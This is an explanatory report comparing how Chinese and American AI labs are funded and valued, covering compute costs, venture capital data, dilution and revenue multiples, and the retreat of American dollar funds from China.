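# How the Funding and Valuations of Chinese AI Labs Compare with Those of American Labs

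## How does an AI lab turn money into a model?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models close to the most capable in the world. Nearly all are American or Chinese, and all need very large sums of money, mostly to pay for computing power. The Chinese labs have far less money. DeepSeek, one of the best known, raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) in a single round in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, while OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion. This and all later yuan amounts are converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate behind *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group.

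### The labs

Some labs are independent companies funded by investors and their own sales. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and has put off its stock-market listing until 2027. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

China has five leading independent AI labs. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, started in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, and avoided outside investors until 2026. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also in Beijing and formerly Zhipu AI, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax, in Shanghai, listed in Hong Kong the same month and earns a good part of its revenue from its video generator, Hailuo. StepFun, also in Shanghai, restructured in 2026 to prepare for a Hong Kong listing.

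Other labs are part of large companies. Google develops its Gemini models in its DeepMind unit and runs them on chips of its own design. Meta pays for its models with advertising revenue from Facebook and Instagram. SpaceX, the rocket company, trains the Grok models and also rents data center capacity to Anthropic and Google. In China, Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao. Tencent and Baidu train models too. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three more big companies starting models of their own: the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the game studio miHoYo.

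### What the money buys

Labs train a model in two stages. In pre-training, thousands of chips run for weeks or months while the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In post-training, the lab refines the model with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. After release, the lab also needs chips to answer users, which engineers call inference, or serving. They call computing power "compute".

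The final training run, which produces the released model, is the most quoted cost but only a small part of the total. Before it, researchers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of final runs by dividing the number of arithmetic operations that went into each released model by the number a chip performs in an hour at realistic efficiency, then multiplying the chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and final runs accounted for 9.6% of that. The share was 12.3% for Z.ai over roughly the year to mid-2025 and 22.6% for MiniMax over roughly the year to September 2025. These estimates have wide error bars. One video model makes up about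 40% of MiniMax's training total, and without its video models the company's share falls to around 12%.

If the leading labs spend most of their research money finding out what works, a trailing lab with less money can skip some of that search by reading their papers and studying their models. It should then put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

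Staff and serving take much of the rest. The two Chinese labs had to publish their accounts in order to list, and Epoch AI, the research institute that also published Denain and Wu's estimates, sorted the expenses by type:

| Share of operating expenses | MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 12% | 3% |
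| Staff | 15% | 23% |
| Everything else | 27% | 15% |

Anthropic's spending follows a similar pattern on a far larger scale. It spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, or 58% of its operating expenses, based on figures in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, and $2.38 billion to serving paying customers.

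Labs buy most of this compute long before they use it, and the price depends on how early they commit. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic rented extra capacity at short notice because demand had exceeded what it had ordered. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company paid $5.0 billion for it, about half of its compute bill for the quarter, at rates well above those in its multi-year contracts. Together with a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching program, this turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million. A lab needs plenty of cash, or lenders behind it, to sign long contracts at the lower price; otherwise it pays more for the same chip-hour or goes without.

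Long contracts carry their own risks. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion of it due in the year after September 30, 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging growth by a single year could bankrupt the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. So a lab may want to raise much more than it is about to spend, to have cash behind its commitments. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

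### Where the money comes from

Most independent labs begin with venture capital. A venture capital fund is a pool of money that buys stakes in young private companies and earns its return when it sells those stakes or the companies list. Most of the money comes from limited partners, who are outside investors such as pension funds, university endowments and, in China especially, local governments. The fund's managers choose the companies, charge a yearly fee and keep part of the profit, commonly about a fifth. A fund usually runs for around ten years. The managers invest during the first few years and spend the rest trying to turn those stakes back into cash.

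Investors get their money out through an exit, normally a stock-market listing or a sale to a bigger company. Until then, any gain is only a reported figure. Gains can be very large. The University of Michigan put $20 million into OpenAI early on, and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives the result as $2 billion.

Exits also determine how big the next fund can be. Suppose a pension fund puts 100 into a venture fund and gets 250 back over ten years. It can commit another 100 to the same managers from the proceeds, and its trustees will probably be glad to. Now suppose that stock exchanges stop accepting young companies halfway through. The managers may still report that the stakes are worth 250, but the pension fund has received nothing, so it has no fresh cash to commit and no proof that the 250 is real. It puts 40 into the next fund, or nothing, and the managers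 then back fewer start-ups with smaller sums. Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) links a recent recovery in China's private fundraising to the reopening of listings in 2025 and livelier trading in Hong Kong, although fund managers were still seeking about 2.5 times as much money as limited partners had available.

The largest funding rounds are now too big for venture funds alone, so much of the money comes from sovereign wealth funds and technology companies. Some of these technology companies also supply the labs they invest in. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and Anthropic rents computing power from both.

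When an AI lab goes public, it can sell new shares and spend the proceeds on chips. Existing owners, such as early investors, can also sell their shares and cash out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers both kinds of sale and warns buyers that the company receives nothing when existing owners sell.

Borrowing doesn't require owners to give up shares, but lenders want interest on fixed dates, which a young company that loses money can't easily promise. Anthropic has borrowed with the help of richer partners. In June 2026 it owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. In another arrangement, called Big Sky, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom backs most of the debt. Convertible notes can make a lab's accounts look alarming, because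 their value rises with the lab's valuation and the lab must record the increase as a loss. Changes in the value of the notes and similar instruments made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. Rhodium Group found that AI companies in China depend on share sales and bank loans and, unlike the big American technology companies, have not yet turned to bonds.

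Labs can also pay for models with revenue, either their own or a parent company's. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly twice its compute bill. The independent Chinese labs started much further from covering their costs. MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 were about six times its revenue, and Z.ai's in the first half of that year were more than eleven times its revenue. Both companies have grown quickly since. Alibaba and ByteDance can cover such losses with money from shopping and advertising. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) points out that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have no mature business or deep reserves to draw on, so their models have to earn back nearly everything the labs spend on compute.

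### Valuation and dilution

A sale of new shares implies a price for the whole company. The post-money valuation is that price with the new money included. Take a lab worth 90 before a round, which then raises 10. Afterward it is worth 100, made up of the old business and 10 in cash, and the new investors own 10 of the 100. The lab has sold 10% of itself. That share is the dilution:

dilution = money raised ÷ post-money valuation

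The earlier owners now have 90% of a lab worth 100, so if the price was fair, their stake is worth the same as before the investment. But they have given up a tenth of the lab's future value.

A higher valuation lets a lab raise more for the same stake. A lab worth $900 billion before a round can raise $100 billion by selling 10% of the company, while a lab worth $10 billion has to sell half the company to raise $10 billion. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research profile, lists three rounds of $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion in September 2025, $30 billion at $380 billion in February 2026, and $65 billion at $965 billion in May 2026. Anthropic sold about 7%, 8% and 7% of the company in these rounds, so the last raised five times as much as the first for a slightly smaller stake. Over all three, the owners from before September gave up about 20% and the company raised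 $108 billion. Had it raised all $108 billion in September, at the price it could get then, they would have given up about 39%.

### Revenue, multiples and cash

Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. It reflects a company's current size, so for a fast-growing company it can be much higher than revenue over the past year. Sacra puts Anthropic's ARR at $80 billion at the end of October 2026, whereas its revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion. Much of that revenue may not recur, because customers who pay by use supplied 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, and they can use less next month.

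ARR figures also go out of date within weeks. In August 2026, Huxiu put the combined ARR of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot at about $2 billion. In September, the figures in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) added up to $3.3 billion for the same three labs. Some of the difference may come from growth and some from method, but the totals don't show how much.

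A company's revenue multiple is its valuation divided by its ARR. A lab worth 100 with an ARR of 5 has a multiple of 20. Investors use the multiple because most labs have no steady profit to compare with the valuation, and Caixin describes ARR as investors' preferred yardstick for Chinese model companies. A high multiple means investors are paying for expected growth. The multiple can halve within a few months if ARR doubles while the valuation stays the same.

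Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived equipment, which for AI mostly means chips, servers and data centers. It is a poor measure of spending by labs that rent their compute. Cloud companies supply all of MiniMax's research compute and most of Z.ai's, so both labs record the cost as an operating expense. The cloud companies may already have recorded the same chips as capex, so adding their capex to the labs' operating expenses can count the chips twice.

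Free cash flow is the cash a business earns minus its capex. American accounting rules don't define it, and The National Law Review's *Free Cash Flow Under the Microscope* (2026) notes that companies calculate it in different ways. For Chinese technology companies, it can reveal more than capex alone. In the second quarter of 2026, Tencent spent 59 billion yuan ($8.8 billion) on capex and made about 51 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) of AI-related prepayments, which lowered its operating cash flow but weren't counted as capex. Rhodium Group puts the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at 170 billion yuan ($25 billion) for 2025 and minus 16 billion yuan (minus $2.4 billion) for the first half of 2026. A parent company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares, much as an independent lab does. Alibaba has announced a sale of new shares to raise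 HK$80 billion for AI, its first since it listed in Hong Kong.

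## How much venture money do Chinese AI companies get compared with American ones?

By the most widely quoted count, American AI companies raised 23 times as much private money as Chinese ones in 2025. For start-ups of every kind, the ratio was about 6 to 1 that year, rose to 12 to 1 in early 2026, and fell below 4 to 1 by the third quarter. The numbers differ partly because databases count different things, and partly because a few American rounds are large enough to change a whole quarter's total.

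### The main counts

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The figures come from the data company Quid and cover venture capital and other private funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The ratio roughly doubled in a year because American investment grew by 160% and Chinese investment by 32%. It was far higher for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, which received $163.6 billion in the US and $1.5 billion in China.

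PitchBook, another database, tracks venture deals of every kind in both countries. The table below adds up the quarterly PitchBook totals published in KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026). The last column comes from *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, by PitchBook analysts Tng and George (2026), which counts only Chinese AI deals.

| $ billions | US, all venture | China, all venture | US ÷ China | China, AI only |
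|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 176.1 | 96.8 | 1.8 | 16.5 |
| 2021 | 358.6 | 146.1 | 2.5 | 23.3 |
| 2022 | 236.5 | 93.7 | 2.5 | 12.1 |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 66.8 | 2.5 | 7.8 |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 58.2 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 54.1 | 5.9 | 10.5 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 413.8 | 57.6 | 7.2 | 9.1 (to April 12) |

Between 2021 and 2025, total venture investment fell by 11% in the US and 63% in China, so the ratio of American to Chinese investment more than doubled. The ratio jumped again in 2026 because US companies raised more in six months than in all of 2021, the previous record year. AI's share of Chinese venture investment rose from 11.7% in 2023 to 19.6% in 2025.

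*China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI companies received more than $380 billion in venture investment in the US between 2023 and 2026, and barely a tenth of that in China. It also cites a Reuters Breakingviews estimate that venture investment across all industries in the first quarter of 2026 was $267 billion in the US and $20 billion in China, a ratio of about 13. KPMG's July figures for that quarter are $268.9 billion and $22.5 billion, a ratio of 12.

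Counts from inside China are higher than PitchBook's. Lee (2026) reports in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* that Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter. PitchBook counted $9.1 billion by April 12.

### Why the totals disagree

The big databases roughly agree on worldwide venture investment in the first nine months of 2026, with the highest total only 7% above the lowest. PitchBook counted $728.3 billion, according to newmoney's *KPMG* (2026). CB Insights counted $698.3 billion, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), and Crunchbase counted $679 billion, according to Legal 500's *Q3 2026* (2026).

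Crunchbase and PitchBook differ much more on Chinese venture investment than on American. For 2024, Crunchbase counted $33 billion in China, according to the Berlin research institute MERICS, and PitchBook counted 76% more. Their American totals for that year are only 21% apart. American venture investment was therefore 5.4 times China's by Crunchbase's count and 3.7 times by PitchBook's.

ITjuzi, a Chinese start-up database, counted more than 300 billion yuan ($45 billion) of AI funding in the first half of 2026, or 48.6% of all start-up funding in China, according to UDN's *陸上半年AI融資市佔近五成 投資界：不快做決策機會就沒了* (2026). That implies a total of about $92 billion, compared with PitchBook's $57.6 billion. American start-ups raised about 4.5 times as much as Chinese ones in that half-year if ITjuzi's total is used, rather than 7.2 times with PitchBook's.

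One likely reason is that many Chinese deals have no public price. Tng and George give an average of $46.9 million per Chinese AI deal in 2025, but $10.5 billion spread over their 1,013 deals is about $10 million each. The average must cover only the deals with a known price, perhaps 220 of them. If the total leaves out the other 800 or so, and each was worth the median of $5.6 million, including them would add about $4.4 billion, or roughly 40%, to the Chinese total. American companies keep some prices private too, but small missing deals change the American total less because it includes rounds of $10 billion or more. Undisclosed deals therefore make the American lead look larger than it is.

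Leaving out state money also makes the gap look wider. Quid's figures omit government guidance funds, which the Chinese government uses to invest in chosen industries, directly or through other funds. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than all the private AI investment Quid has found in China since 2013. Spread evenly over those years, that is $7.7 billion a year, and adding it to China's 2025 figure cuts the ratio from 23 to 14. If nearly all of it came in the last ten of those years, the yearly amount was about $18 billion and the ratio drops to 9. Both adjusted ratios are probably too low, because guidance funds often invest alongside private investors in rounds that Quid may already count.

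Corporate money increases the American lead. Databases count the whole round even if a technology company supplied most of it, and technology companies join most of the largest American rounds. According to KPMG's figures, rounds with at least one corporate investor made up 88% of American venture money and 58% of Asian venture money in the first quarter of 2026. The US raised 8.1 times as much as Asia in total, but only 2.3 times as much when those rounds are excluded.

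Venture data leaves out what big companies spend on their own models. ByteDance and Alibaba pay for much of China's AI development this way, as Google and Meta do in the US. Rhodium Group estimates that China's AI buildout, most of which big companies pay for, is 15–20% the size of America's. That makes the American buildout five to seven times as large, so including this spending would bring Stanford's ratio down.

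Databases also leave out money that companies raise by listing. Z.ai, MiniMax and two Chinese chip designers together raised $2.4 billion in Hong Kong within eight days in January 2026, which would increase PitchBook's count of Chinese AI funding up to mid-April by about a quarter. But American listings were far larger. SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI lab xAI earlier in the year, raised $85.7 billion in June, and the chipmaker Cerebras raised $5.5 billion in May. Adding these listings to the venture totals for the half-year raises the ratio of American to Chinese funding from 7.2 to 8.4.

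Venture totals also exclude money that companies raise by selling shares after they list. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in January and Anthropic in November, so future totals will miss a growing part of what the labs raise, and more of the missing money will probably be American.

A broad definition of AI also narrows the gap, because the American lead is greatest among companies that build large models. PitchBook's largest Chinese AI deals since 2023 include $1.5 billion for Avatr, which makes electric cars, and $2.0 billion for Rokid, which makes smart glasses. Avatr accounts for about 14% of the 2024 total and Rokid for 22% of the 2026 total up to mid-April.

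Some PitchBook entries are doubtful. The database lists a $700 million investment in DeepSeek in August 2025, but Fortune (2026) describes the lab's $7.4 billion round in 2026 as its first from outside investors. Removing the earlier deal would cut China's AI total for 2025 by 7%.

### How much of the gap is a few giant rounds?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 67.3% of the world's $255.5 billion in AI venture funding, according to PitchBook data cited by Lee. The three companies raised more than ten times as much as all Chinese AI start-ups combined, even using the higher estimate of Chinese funding.

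PitchBook's figures for all venture investment can be compared with and without the labs' rounds. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30.6 billion and xAI $20 billion, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026). Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second quarter. For a fair comparison, the big Chinese lab rounds must also be removed. These came to about $1.3 billion in the first quarter, for Moonshot and StepFun, and $11.9 billion in the second, for DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot.

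| $ billions | US | China | US ÷ China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 268.9 | 22.5 | 12.0 |
| Jan–Mar, without these labs | 96.3 | 21.2 | 4.5 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 144.9 | 35.1 | 4.1 |
| Apr–Jun, without these labs | 79.9 | 23.2 | 3.4 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 413.8 | 57.6 | 7.2 |
| Jan–Jun, without these labs | 176.2 | 44.4 | 4.0 |

The frontier labs account for about 63% of the difference in dollars over the half-year. Without them, the ratio of American to Chinese funding is 4.0, still well above the 2.5 of 2021 to 2023, so Chinese start-ups have lost ground outside these labs as well. Other large deals explain part of the remaining gap. GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026) reports that the US total for the first quarter falls to $72.2 billion without its five largest deals, which include the self-driving company Waymo and the data company Databricks. That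 is still about three times everything Chinese start-ups raised.

For AI alone, the published PitchBook figures give only limits on the ratio of American to Chinese funding. Outside the three American labs, AI companies worldwide raised about $83.5 billion in the first quarter, including $9.1 billion raised by Chinese companies. American AI companies other than the three labs therefore raised at most about eight times as much as Chinese ones. With the three labs included, the ratio was at least 19.

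Databases sometimes disagree even on the giant rounds. PitchBook recorded $20 billion for xAI in the first quarter, while CB Insights recorded $7.5 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Hits Record Highs in Q1 2026 as AI Dominance Continues* (2026). Using the lower number would reduce the first-quarter ratio only from 12.0 to 11.4, because OpenAI's round was much bigger.

### The market beyond the leaders

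Stanford HAI counts 1,953 AI companies that raised their first funding in the US in 2025, compared with 161 in China, which had fewer than the United Kingdom. The Chinese count looks low, since PitchBook found 1,013 Chinese AI deals that year. Some of those deals were later rounds for companies that already had investors, and Quid, which supplies Stanford's data, leaves out the smallest companies. But Quid probably also misses some Chinese start-ups.

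The decline in early-stage funding is easier to trace because the figures come from one database, PitchBook, which uses "early-stage" for the rounds that usually follow a start-up's seed funding. Chinese AI companies raised $10.4 billion in such rounds in 2021 and $3.3 billion in 2025. That 68% fall was steeper than the 55% fall in all Chinese AI venture investment over the same years.

In 2024 Moonshot, MiniMax and Baichuan, another model developer, each raised more than $650 million in rounds that PitchBook classed as early-stage. Together they raised $2.3 billion, so ordinary start-ups received much less than that year's early-stage total.

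Investors have been moving toward larger deals for established companies. The median Chinese AI deal grew from $4 million in 2020 to $5.6 million in 2025 and $7.4 million in early 2026. The median for chip companies was much higher, at $35 million in 2025. The government has tried to make up for some of the decline in early-stage funding. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that it has pushed state money toward young AI companies since early 2025, and that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in the past two years.

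Investors also wait longer than they used to to get their money back. Tng and George put the median time for a Chinese AI company to reach an exit at five to six years in the late 2010s and nearly ten years in 2025. Ten years is about the whole life of a venture fund, so the long wait makes the next fund harder to raise. The 2025 median comes from only 22 exits, though, and older chip and hardware companies raise it. In the first months of 2026, the median was just under nine years. Z.ai listed less than seven years after its founding, and MiniMax listed after about four.

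Chinese AI exits were worth a combined $75.1 billion in 2021, but most of that came from a single company, the video app Kuaishou. The total was $8.3 billion in 2023 and $19.6 billion in 2025. By April 12, the 2026 total had already reached $25.9 billion, largely because of the January listings.

### The rebound in 2026

Chinese venture investment hit its low point in the second quarter of 2025, at $10.5 billion for companies of all kinds. It then rose every quarter, to $35.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the most since late 2021. Four rounds, for DeepSeek, ByteDance, StepFun and Moonshot, made up 42% of that quarter's total. The remaining $20.2 billion was nearly twice the total for all companies a year earlier, so the recovery reached well beyond the labs. A stricter definition of venture capital would exclude ByteDance's $3 billion, because it is a large, mature company.

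Chinese venture funds have started raising money again, though it is hard to tell how much. Yap reports that newly registered funds had 154 billion yuan ($23 billion) under management in the first five months of 2026, already more than in all of 2025. PitchBook's numbers look much weaker, with venture funds across Asia raising only $15.3 billion in the first half of the year and $32.1 billion by the end of September, compared with $51.6 billion in all of 2025. PitchBook probably misses many funds that raise their money in yuan, and the Chinese registrations may include money that investors have promised but not yet paid.

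The recovery paused in the third quarter. UDN's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源* (2026), which reports KPMG's latest figures, gives venture investment of $27.2 billion in China and $98.4 billion in the US. Those are falls of 23% and 32% from the second-quarter figures KPMG published in July. The Chinese fall may be smaller, because UDN gives Asia's second-quarter total as $44.6 billion, revised down from $50.8 billion in the July report. If the whole revision was Chinese, investment in China fell by only 6%.

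The third-quarter ratio of 3.6 was the lowest in two years, mainly because no American lab raised sums close to those of the spring. The largest American deal in KPMG's figures for the quarter is $5 billion for Databricks, but CB Insights counts a $10 billion round for OpenAI. Including that round would raise the ratio to 4.0.

National totals for the fourth quarter aren't out yet. KPMG (2026) expects steady growth in Asia, with state money supporting China. DeepSeek's October round of about $15 billion equals more than half of what Chinese start-ups raised in the third quarter, so the Chinese total will probably rise again unless other investment has fallen sharply.

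## Why did American funds leave China, and what keeps them out now?

For about two decades, American investors supplied much of the early money behind China's internet companies, but most of them then stopped. According to ION Analytics, funds that raise dollars to invest in China took in $26.9 billion in 2022 and $2.7 billion in 2024, a 90% fall. American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI took effect only after that, in January 2025, although investors had expected them since 2023. The restrictions now help keep American money out, as do obstacles that Beijing has added.

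### The dollar-fund model

Dollar funds invest in China with dollars raised abroad, and yuan funds invest with yuan raised inside China. The dollar funds' limited partners were often American university endowments, foundations and pension funds. The funds' managers mostly worked in Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong, some under a famous American name. Sequoia Capital, an early backer of Apple and Google, opened a China arm in 2005 under Neil Shen, a Chinese entrepreneur whose team chose its own investments.

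Chinese law limits foreign ownership of internet companies, so lawyers devised an offshore structure to get around the limits. The founders register a holding company, usually in the Cayman Islands, which sets up a subsidiary in China. They also hold a second Chinese company in their own names, called a variable interest entity (VIE), which has the internet licenses. The subsidiary signs contracts with the VIE that give the subsidiary control of the business and its profits. Foreign investors buy shares in the holding company, which has a claim on the business but doesn't own it. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all have their legal home in the Cayman Islands, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*.

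The Cayman company could list in New York, where investors accepted start-ups that were still losing money, while mainland exchanges required a record of profits until 2019. A fund that sold its shares in New York received dollars outside China, so it could pay its limited partners without needing Chinese officials' permission to move the money. Alibaba's New York listing in 2014 raised $25 billion, a world record at the time. In January 2023, the three largest American exchanges still listed 252 Chinese companies (Luong 2024, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*).

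Luong, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that well-known American investors brought credibility as well as money, because other investors see their backing as a sign of quality. After Intel's venture arm invested in Easy Tech, a Chinese AI chip company, a state-backed fund from the city of Zhuhai also invested.

Beijing tolerated the contracts but had never clearly endorsed them, so every foreign stake depended on that tolerance continuing.

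### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

The crackdown began with Ant Group, the payments and lending company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ant planned to raise about $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest listing ever. In late October 2020, Ma criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. On November 3, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing there, and Ant halted its Hong Kong listing. The following April, the antitrust regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms. Officials said they were fighting the "disorderly expansion of capital".

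The ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in its New York listing on June 30, 2021. Two days later, China's internet regulator opened a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from signing up new users, and on July 4 it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and a month later the regulator fined it 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion).

The ban on for-profit tutoring went further and wiped out a whole industry. On July 24, 2021, the government ordered companies that taught school subjects to become nonprofits. It also barred them from raising money on stock markets and barred foreigners from holding stakes in them, including through VIE contracts. The news had leaked the day before, and the New York shares of TAL Education, New Oriental and Gaotu each fell by more than half in one session. Dollar funds had also invested heavily in unlisted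 tutoring start-ups, and those stakes lost most of their value too.

China then introduced new listing rules. Since February 2022, an internet platform that holds personal data on more than a million users, a low threshold for a Chinese consumer app, has needed a security review before listing in a foreign country. Listing in Hong Kong does not automatically require this review. Since March 2023, every mainland business that lists abroad or in Hong Kong, even through a Cayman company, has had to file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission.

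American officials also made it harder for investors to exit through US listings. Under a December 2020 law, Chinese companies could be removed from American exchanges if US inspectors couldn't check their auditors' work, and the two governments didn't settle that dispute until late 2022. In July 2021, the US Securities and Exchange Commission held up new Chinese listings until companies disclosed more about the risks of their offshore structures.

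The Nasdaq Golden Dragon China Index, which tracks Chinese companies listed in the US, lost about three-quarters of its value between February 2021 and October 2022. Rising interest rates were hurting technology shares everywhere by then, but the Nasdaq Composite fell only about a third from its peak.

New York's stock exchanges have never fully reopened to Chinese start-ups. The self-driving company WeRide listed on Nasdaq in October 2024 at a valuation of $4.3 billion but raised only $120 million, Tng and George note. In September 2025, Nasdaq proposed stricter standards aimed at market manipulation. These affect small listings, which make up most of the listings Chinese companies are planning, according to Walkers' *When listing is not an option* (2026).

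### The retreat

Dollar fundraising for China held up through 2022, fell to $12.9 billion in 2023 by ION's count, and collapsed in 2024. The data company Preqin reports lower totals but a similar fall, from a high of $17.3 billion in 2022 to less than $1 billion in 2024 up to September (Fortune, 2024). A handful of firms accounted for the 2022 peak, with Sequoia's China arm alone raising about $9 billion.

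Fundraising was still weak in the first half of 2025, when nine funds focused on mainland China raised a total of $350 million, according to S&P Global's *Tariff concerns, exit outlook dampen mainland China private equity fundraising* (2025). That total also comes from Preqin, which probably misses many yuan funds.

Two of the best-known American firms separated from their China arms in 2023. In June, Sequoia announced a split into three independent firms, and its China business became HongShan. Sequoia blamed confusion over the shared brand and conflicts between companies that its different arms had backed. In September, GGV Capital announced a similar split, and its American and Asian halves became Notable Capital and Granite Asia. The splits changed who managed the money more than they withdrew it from China. HongShan kept the dollar funds it had already raised, some of them from American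 limited partners.

The House of Representatives' committee on competition with China opened an inquiry into American venture firms in July 2023 and published its report, *The CCP's Investors*, in February 2024. The committee traced at least $3 billion from GGV, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Walden International and Sequoia's China arm into Chinese companies working on critical technologies, including $1.9 billion into AI companies. It said that some of the companies had helped China's military or its surveillance of Uyghurs, and it called for legal limits on such investment. These sums are small compared with the $23.3 billion that all investors put into Chinese AI in 2021 alone, but few firms that manage money for public pension funds want to be named in such a report.

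### Which cause mattered most?

The crackdown, the closed exits, higher American interest rates, China's slower economy and pressure from Washington all overlapped. Comparisons over time and between countries can separate some of their effects.

Interest rates hurt venture capital everywhere. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to above 5% between March 2022 and July 2023, so a pension fund could earn a decent return on government bonds without tying its money up for ten years. The PitchBook totals behind the previous section's table show how the two countries fared, beside ION's figures for dollar funds:

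| | US venture investment, compared with 2021 | Chinese venture investment, compared with 2021 | Raised by dollar funds for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −34% | −36% | $26.9 billion |
| 2023 | −54% | −54% | $12.9 billion |
| 2024 | −40% | −60% | $2.7 billion |

Up to 2023, funding for Chinese start-ups fell by no larger a share than funding for American ones, despite the crackdown. This suggests that interest rates were the main cause of the early fall. But the Chinese totals include yuan investment, some of which may have replaced lost dollar funding, so the comparison could hide an exit by American funds that had already begun.

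Interest rates can't explain why American investment recovered in 2024 while Chinese investment kept falling, because a limited partner faced the same bond yields whichever country it was considering. Venture funds worldwide raised 20% less in 2024 than in 2023, according to Fortune (2025), and private equity and venture funds focused on Asia raised 29% less, according to Vidal and Gupta (2025). Dollar funds for China raised 79% less. Managers in Japan raised a record $13.9 billion and those in India $5.5 billion. Excluding yuan funds, China had been Asia's largest fundraising market in 15 of the previous 20 years.

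Slower growth is a weak explanation on its own, since China's official growth rate in 2024 was about 5% and Japan's economy barely grew. The drop in fundraising by yuan funds shows that domestic problems also mattered, because neither the Federal Reserve nor Congress has much influence over those funds. By Preqin's count, they raised nearly $125 billion in 2017 and $5.4 billion in 2024 up to September. The decline started three years before regulators stopped Ant's listing, so the crackdown can't account for all of it.

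The crackdown and the closed exits are hard to treat as rival explanations, because the crackdown did much to close the exits. They also explain why dollar fundraising peaked a year after the Didi affair. In 2022, limited partners were still reinvesting gains from the listings of the 2010s and judging managers on those results. New commitments dried up once the payouts did. Investors' own accounts fit this explanation. Chuang reported in *China's private capital fundraising sinks to record low of US$3.4 billion* that private funds of all kinds focused on China raised $3.4 billion in the second quarter of 2024, against a quarterly average of $45 billion in 2019 to 2021, and that investors blamed the economy and uncertain exits. ION also lists geopolitical tension among investors' worries.

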